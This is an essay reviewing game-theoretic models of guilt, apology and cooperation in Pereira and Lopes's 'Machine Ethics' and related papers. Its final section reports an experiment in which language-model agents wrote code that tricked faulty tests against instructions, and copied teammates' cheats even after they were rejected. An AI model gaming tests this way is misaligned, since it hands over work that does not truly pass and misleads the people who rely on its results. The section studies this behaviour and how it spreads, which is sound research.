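In simulations with 100 agents, both social guilt and cooperation peaked when the guilt cost was close to c. Just above that point, repeat offenders lose and cooperators have only a slight advantage over reformers. At higher guilt costs, cooperators replaced reformers more easily, and defectors came to dominate. Non-social guilt never became established.

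### Neighbours instead of strangers

These results assume a well-mixed population, in which everyone meets everyone. Cimpeanu and colleagues also placed 900 agents on a square lattice, a grid on which each agent plays with and copies only its four neighbours. With b = 2 and γs at 0 or 0.1, social reformers dominated for guilt costs from about 1 to 8. Guilt and cooperation survived over a much wider range of costs than in the well-mixed population.

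Clustering explains much of the difference. Agents copy their neighbours, so similar agents end up side by side and mostly meet each other. A social reformer on a straight border with defectors has three reformers and one defector as neighbours. With γ = 1.5 and γs = 1, the cost at which reformers lost before, its total payoff is 3 × 6.5 − 10 = 9.5, while the defector across from it earns 0. Reformers can therefore advance along the border.

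Non-social reformers need a larger benefit to out-earn defectors. In the same position, they would earn 12 against the defector's 18 if b = 2, but 66 against the defector's 36 if b = 4. In the lattice simulations, some non-social guilt survived at intermediate guilt costs when social guilt was costly.

Non-social guilt did much better on scale-free networks, where most agents have few connections and a few hubs have many. Cimpeanu and colleagues used ten such networks of 1,000 agents, with an average of four connections per agent. At b = 4, non-social guilt was common across the range of costs tested, and cooperation was higher than on the lattice. Agents on the scale-free networks could gain from guilt without giving up payoff to find out whether their partners felt it too.

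Some of this cooperation would have occurred without guilt. Scale-free networks are known to support cooperation by themselves, because cooperators can cluster around hubs. On the lattice at b = 4, unconditional cooperators were the most common strategy over a wide range of costs. In the border example, they would earn 80 to the defectors' 40, more than non-social reformers earn. The simulations are better evidence that guilt can survive among neighbours than that neighbours need it to cooperate.

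Pereira and Lopes give a simpler account in *Machine Ethics*, in which cheats who feel guilty apologise and restore trust, and their descendants inherit the trait until it becomes dominant. They add that guilt is worthwhile only if others can feel it, which agrees with the 2017 model. But even in that model guilt became dominant only within a limited range of costs, and the later work adds cycles in which guilt repeatedly gives way to other strategies. "Becomes dominant" describes a lattice with low-cost social guilt fairly well, but not well-mixed populations in general.

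### A separate model of guilt

*When It's Good to Feel Bad* (Rosenstock and O'Connor, 2018) is a useful check on earlier findings because its model is built differently. Rosenstock and O'Connor, philosophers of science at the University of California, Irvine, present their results partly as a test of whether those findings hold under other assumptions. The check is not wholly independent, since Pereira edited the paper for the journal and Martinez-Vaquero was one of its reviewers.

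Their agents make mistakes in a repeated prisoner's dilemma but don't sign agreements beforehand. In each round, both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. A guilt-prone agent cooperates until its partner defects, and then defects for the rest of the game unless the partner apologises. It also apologises for its own mistakes. A faker always defects and apologises afterwards, and its partner believes each apology with a certain probability. The other agents are unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors and unforgiving agents that never apologise.

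Apology can succeed here without a prior agreement, so the agreement in the 2015 model supports apology but is not always necessary. The threat of permanent defection gives offenders a reason to apologise, and the chance that an apology will not be believed helps to limit faking. Fakers also lose more payoff by apologising because they do it more often. In a game of twenty rounds with a 1% error rate, a guilt-prone agent makes a mistake about once in five games, whereas a faker has to apologise after almost every round.

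If fake apologies always worked and agents made no mistakes, fakers would earn 3 a round minus the cost of the apology, while honest agents would earn 2 from each other. An apology would therefore have to cost more than 1 to deter fakers. As in the 2015 model, the cost would have to exceed what the offender gains by defecting. When partners can sometimes detect a fake apology, a lower cost is enough.

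Rosenstock and O'Connor ran 10,000 simulations from different starting mixes of strategies to see how often guilt-prone agents took over. Of the apology costs tested, 0.4 was best for guilt when partners believed 95% of fake apologies, and 0.2 was best when they believed 90%. When fakes were easier to spot, any cost made guilt less likely to take over, because it burdened honest agents without adding much protection. Longer relationships helped guilt in this model as well.

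But unconditional defection is stable no matter how much payoff an agent gives up to apologize or how hard guilt is to fake. A few guilt-prone agents among defectors do worse than the defectors, so guilt can spread only if enough agents are already prone to it or if something such as clustering brings those agents together.

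## From simulated populations to moral machines

In chapters 16 and 17 of *Machine Ethics*, Pereira and Lopes apply the results of the models to real machines. They do not set out their argument in steps, but it amounts to this:

1. Machines already make decisions that affect people, and they will increasingly have to work with one another where no human can intervene.
2. Agents that work together need shared moral rules, because each can gain by exploiting the others.
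3. Neither majority opinion nor any single moral theory is a reliable source of such rules.
4. Human moral capacities spread because they helped groups to cooperate, and evolutionary game theory can identify which ones do so.
5. In the models, keeping promises, feeling guilt and making costly apologies all promote cooperation.
6. The value of a moral act does not depend on whether a human or a machine performs it.
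7. Moral machines should therefore have a sense of guilt and the ability to apologise.

Robots from different manufacturers would need shared rules to work together on a space mission, deep under water or in a disaster zone. They would run different software and perhaps serve competing companies, yet they would have to cooperate without human help. Pereira and Lopes want to avoid sending robots to Mars that then destroy each other. They see similar risks in a shopping centre, where one of the robot guards might belong to a gang that plans to kidnap wealthy customers. A robot in such a group is much like an agent in the models, since it needs partners but cannot assume that they intend to cooperate.

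Pereira and Lopes see little sense in asking whether the agent behind a moral act is artificial, biological or a hybrid, because "an apology will always be an apology". In *A Complex Cognitive Ecosystem*, a chapter of the same book, Pereira and Lopes (2020) give the related reason that people already live alongside others with conflicting moralities, so artificial agents make an old problem more complex without changing its nature.

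### Where machines should get their morals

Pereira and Lopes reject the idea of collecting people's answers to moral dilemmas and programming a machine to give the most common one. They argue that the most common answer in a culture or an age group may be wrong, and the machine would then perpetuate the mistake.

Pereira and Lopes begin their case against relying on a single moral theory with a charity dinner, where a benefactor poses for photographs while signing a cheque for 100,000 euros. A utilitarian approves, since the money will keep a children's institution running. A Kantian sees no moral worth in the gift, because the motive is self-promotion. Pereira and Lopes warn that a machine built on one such theory could turn out to be an "unspeakable monstrosity", and they prefer a selective combination. The example shows that the theories disagree, but combining them requires a way to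 settle such disagreements. In the princess game, people provide one. The robot first kills a human guard rather than fight a giant spider, because its odds are better against the guard. The princess refuses to be saved by a killer, and a new rule against killing humans then overrides the robot's calculation.

Pereira and Lopes hope that morality can instead emerge from interaction, much as they think it did in human evolution. They cite Alan Turing's suggestion that researchers should imitate a child's developing mind rather than an adult's. For the near future, they recommend a more conventional approach in which engineers begin with clearly defined norms for particular places, such as hospitals and libraries, and let machines adapt to the local culture, provided the machines always treat similar cases alike.

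People would have to write those norms in advance, and the models are of little help in deciding what to write. In another of the book's examples, a nursing-home resident with a terrible headache asks a robot for stronger painkillers. The robot isn't allowed to hand them out without a doctor's approval, and no doctor is available. A capacity for guilt could make the robot regret a wrong choice, but someone must first decide whether it would be wrong to give the painkillers or to withhold them.

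### Thinking about what might have been

Pereira and Lopes also want machines to think counterfactually, that is, to work out what another choice would have brought. Pereira and Santos (2019), in *Counterfactual thinking in cooperation dynamics*, compared this with copying in a group version of the stag hunt game. In the two-player version, hunters who pursue a stag together get 4 each. A hunter who goes after a hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts a stag alone gets nothing. Nobody gains by abandoning a partner who cooperates, so the difficulty is being confident that the partner will cooperate.

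In the group version, six players drawn from a population of 50 each decide whether to contribute 1. If at least three contribute, the total is multiplied by 5.5 and shared equally among all six. Otherwise it is lost. With three contributors, everyone receives 2.75 and each contributor nets 1.75, while two contributors would each lose 1. A player should therefore contribute if exactly two others do, but a fourth contributor adds only 0.92 to their own share and would be 0.08 better off not contributing.

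An agent can copy others based on what they earn, or it can use counterfactual thinking and work out what it would have earned by choosing differently if everyone else's choices had stayed the same. With these numbers, contributions tend to grow under copying only once 17 of the 50 agents contribute, whereas under counterfactual thinking 12 are enough. One reason is that a copying agent ignores how its own switch would affect its group. It also needs a contributor to copy, and there are few of them when cooperation is low.

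Errors also help. With 12 contributors, a defector would still lose 0.18 on average by switching, but agents somewhat misjudge their payoffs, and the 38 defectors have more chances to switch by mistake than the 12 contributors.

Over the long run, the copying population spent most of its time with few contributors, while the counterfactual thinkers maintained a mix of contributors and defectors. When Pereira and Santos combined the two ways of learning, even a small share of counterfactual thinking produced high cooperation. They suggest that a few artificial counterfactual thinkers could make a human population more cooperative, but they want to confirm this in a model that treats people and machines as separate populations.

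However, the effect depends on the threshold. If any number of contributions produces a benefit, the game becomes an ordinary public goods game, in which each player gains 0.08 by holding back. An agent that correctly works out the alternatives will hold back, and Pereira and Santos found that counterfactual thinking made little difference in this game. Counterfactual thinking therefore does not solve the kind of dilemma for which Pereira, Han and colleagues built the models of promises and guilt. Pereira and Santos also acknowledge that they make a strong assumption by letting agents know the payoffs of choices they did not make.

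Pereira and Lopes want a machine to be able to think that, knowing what it knows today, it would have been better to act differently. In the population model, "better" means better for the agent itself. In *Bridging Two Realms of Machine Ethics*, Pereira and Saptawijaya describe a program that uses counterfactuals in a more clearly moral way, to test whether a harm was a means to a good end or only a side effect. Some philosophers use this distinction to decide what is permissible. Suppose someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it hits a man whose body stops it before it reaches five others. If the trolley had not hit him, the five would have died, so the harm was a means and the program classes the act as impermissible. Machines that reflect on their wrongs would need something like this ability, which the population model does not test.

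### What the models can show about human morality

Pereira and Lopes write that the guilt model shows there is a reason guilt developed and spread through society. In their chapter on the cognitive ecosystem, they say only that there is enough data to "conjecture" that evolutionary game theory can account for human morals, and this weaker wording fits the evidence better.

O'Connor (2019), one of the two philosophers who developed the separate model of guilt, explains why in *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology*. Evolutionary models explain behaviour, not psychology, because an organism's inner life affects its survival only through what it does. If apologising spreads in a model, the apologies could come from guilt or from fear of revenge. Researchers therefore need other evidence about which traits people have and what those traits make them do.

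O'Connor uses such evidence to choose between models of guilt. The economist Robert Frank had proposed that moral emotions evolved as signals of good character that are hard to fake. A model can show guilt evolving this way, but guilt has no distinctive facial expression or posture, so other people cannot simply see it. O'Connor therefore puts more weight on the sacrifices guilty people accept when they make amends. She calls even this explanation partial because it leaves out culture, which shapes what people feel guilty about.

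In a short paper, *Machine Ethics: Evolutionary Teachings*, Pereira reasonably replies that an evolutionary account does not replace psychology, since psychology explains how the moral sense works and evolutionary theory explains how it came about. But connecting the two levels requires evidence that the simulations cannot provide. Pereira and Lopes also appeal to the physicist Richard Feynman's principle that we understand only what we can build. Even if that is true, building one working version of guilt does not show that human guilt works the same way.

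Another difficulty is that the modeller chooses which strategies compete, and can leave some out. In his paper, for example, Pereira reports the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's view that the most dangerous free-riders in early human groups were bullies, who took what they wanted, and that mathematical models of altruism had not included them.

The modellers' best defence is that they include difficult opponents. They added fake committers to exploit promises and repeat offenders to exploit guilt, and mutation keeps bringing these strategies back. O'Connor also defends models as a way to rule out stories that merely sound plausible. For example, the biologist John Maynard Smith's modelling helped to refute a popular account of how altruism evolved for the good of the group. The finding that agents who feel guilty towards everyone lose out in a well-mixed population is useful for the same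 reason, because it corrects the idea that guilt spreads wherever it makes people behave better.

It is also uncertain whether cooperation or morality came first. In his paper, Pereira favours the hypothesis that cooperation did, and that as people grew more dependent on one another, it became worthwhile to have morals that attracted good partners. In the population models, by contrast, the modellers add a moral capacity and measure how much cooperation follows. Cooperation and morality may have reinforced each other, but simulations that begin with a moral capacity cannot show which came first.

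Even a correct history would not show that the surviving rules are right. O'Connor lists favouritism towards one's own group among the traits that probably evolved to regulate helpful behaviour, and revenge does well in the repeated games. The book's argument also contains a tension. Pereira and Lopes distrust majority opinion because the majority may be wrong, yet a strategy that has taken over a population is just what most of its members do.

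Their best answer is that they value more than survival. They look for strategies that are sustainable and benefit everyone concerned, and they insist on treating similar cases alike. These standards are defensible, but they come from Pereira and Lopes, not from the models. A simulation can then help show whether a rule that people have independent reasons to accept would last.

### What the models can show about machines

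In the models, guilt is an amount that the modeller subtracts from an agent's payoff. The book's lack of detail about the programs surprised White, a broadly sympathetic reviewer. Without that detail, readers who rely on the book alone could easily mistake guilt for a feeling.

Pereira and Lopes can reply that a machine needs only the function of guilt, which is to make it stop offending and repair the damage. If evolution acts on behaviour, as O'Connor argues, the function may be all that cooperation requires. But this works only if the penalty that guilt imposes has consequences for the machine. In a simulation it does, because other agents seldom copy those with low payoffs. A robot that subtracts 1.5 from an internal score loses nothing unless the score affects what it does next or whether its owner keeps using it. Without such an effect, its apology carries no penalty and is insincere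 by the models' own standard. Compensation from the robot's owner would be more convincing, since the injured party could check that it had arrived.

White asks who should assign guilt once religion no longer does. He regards religions as inventions that direct people towards a common good, and finds this point missing from the book. He hopes research like Pereira's can help societies design successors to religion. In the guilt models, the modeller decides which acts count as wrong. For real machines, a manufacturer or regulator would have to decide, and would then hold much of the moral authority that Pereira and Lopes hoped would emerge from interaction.

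Engineers can also choose a machine's traits instead of waiting for them to evolve. If a single agency ran the Mars mission, it could install the same cooperative rules in every robot, and guilt might then only lower their payoffs. The example of different manufacturers is a good reply. Buyers will prefer robots that do well, and manufacturers will copy successful designs, so the market will produce something like natural selection.

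But this reply creates a problem for the recommendation, because a company that sold robots prone to guilt might see shameless competitors exploit them, unless its robots could easily tell which partners shared the trait. Pereira and Lopes call for legally binding international norms with proper monitoring, which could require all manufacturers to act together. Cooperation would then depend in large part on the norms and their enforcement.

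A more serious objection is that cooperation can harm people outside the group. The prisoner's dilemma is about two suspects who would benefit by keeping quiet to the police, and Pereira and colleagues describe the cooperation that can develop in repeated play as "honour amongst thieves". Suppose two companies use software agents to set prices. If high prices bring each company an extra 1 and cost their customers 3 in total, the companies gain 2 together, but companies and customers combined lose 1. Agents that kept their promises and apologised for undercutting each other would make this cartel more stable. They would have no reason to feel guilty towards the customers, who are not players in the game.

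Pereira and Lopes intend their work to benefit society as a whole, and international norms could forbid such cartels. The judgement that one is wrong would then come from the law, while the machines' moral capacities might make the cartel harder to break up.

Even among the players, more cooperation can leave everyone worse off. In *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare*, Han, Duong and Perc (2024) compared agents that punish defectors with agents that reward cooperators. Their game has donation-game payoffs, with b = 2 and c = 1, so a defector who meets a cooperator gets 2 while the cooperator loses 1. If the cooperator then pays 1 to punish the defector by taking 3, the cooperator ends with −2 and the defector with −1. Their total is −3, while two defectors would get 0.

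Punishment usually led to more cooperation than reward, but to a lower total payoff. The difference in payoff partly reflects an assumption that a reward can be worth more than it costs. If a reward costs 1 and is worth 3, two agents who reward each other earn 3 each instead of 1. When an institution funded the incentives, total payoff sometimes peaked well below full cooperation, at about 50% cooperation for one inefficient reward scheme and 80% for one efficient punishment scheme.

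Han and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge such mechanisms by total payoff after all costs, including the cost of enforcing commitments. Total payoff would be a better target for machine design than cooperation alone, but theirs covers only the players and the institution. A cartel could therefore still score well unless the designer also included its customers' payoffs.

### Cheating among language-model agents

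Experiments with AI agents can test whether misconduct spreads among machines that work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied about 20,000 agents built on language models, most of them on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade code that tricked the test and told agents to report any task they could not complete.

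Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. These results support the concern in the book that one machine's behaviour can undermine a whole group.

In the evolutionary models, agents mostly copy strategies that earn more, but many of Vaid's agents copied cheats that had failed. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too. Adding a note that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance and penalised the cheater reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. A likely reason is that even a rejected cheat showed other agents how to pass the test. Penalties may therefore contain cheating among such agents less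 than the evolutionary models suggest.

Timing also mattered. When a cheat carried no label, a warning from an honest teammate reduced the number of cheats from 54 to 18 out of 84. If the system had already accepted the cheat, most agents cheated despite a warning. This is a reason to establish rules before misconduct succeeds. However, the warnings were not commitments, because the agents promised nothing and owed no compensation.

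One model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, resisted cheating and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid suggests that differences in training may partly explain this. If so, developers can instil resistance to cheating without a population having to evolve it. But the ranking of models may not hold elsewhere. Vaid cites another team's study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

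The experiments do not test the remedies that Pereira and Lopes propose. The agents could not make binding promises or pay compensation, and the design had no equivalent of a guilt cost. The models did not evolve either, because Vaid kept their weights fixed. In most of the experiments, he also planted the first cheat. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figure fell to 39%, so the habit hardly passed from one agent to the next.

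*From Apology to Action* comes closer to testing a remedy. Compensation did not reliably restore cooperation in that study, which is a reason for caution about step 7 of the argument.
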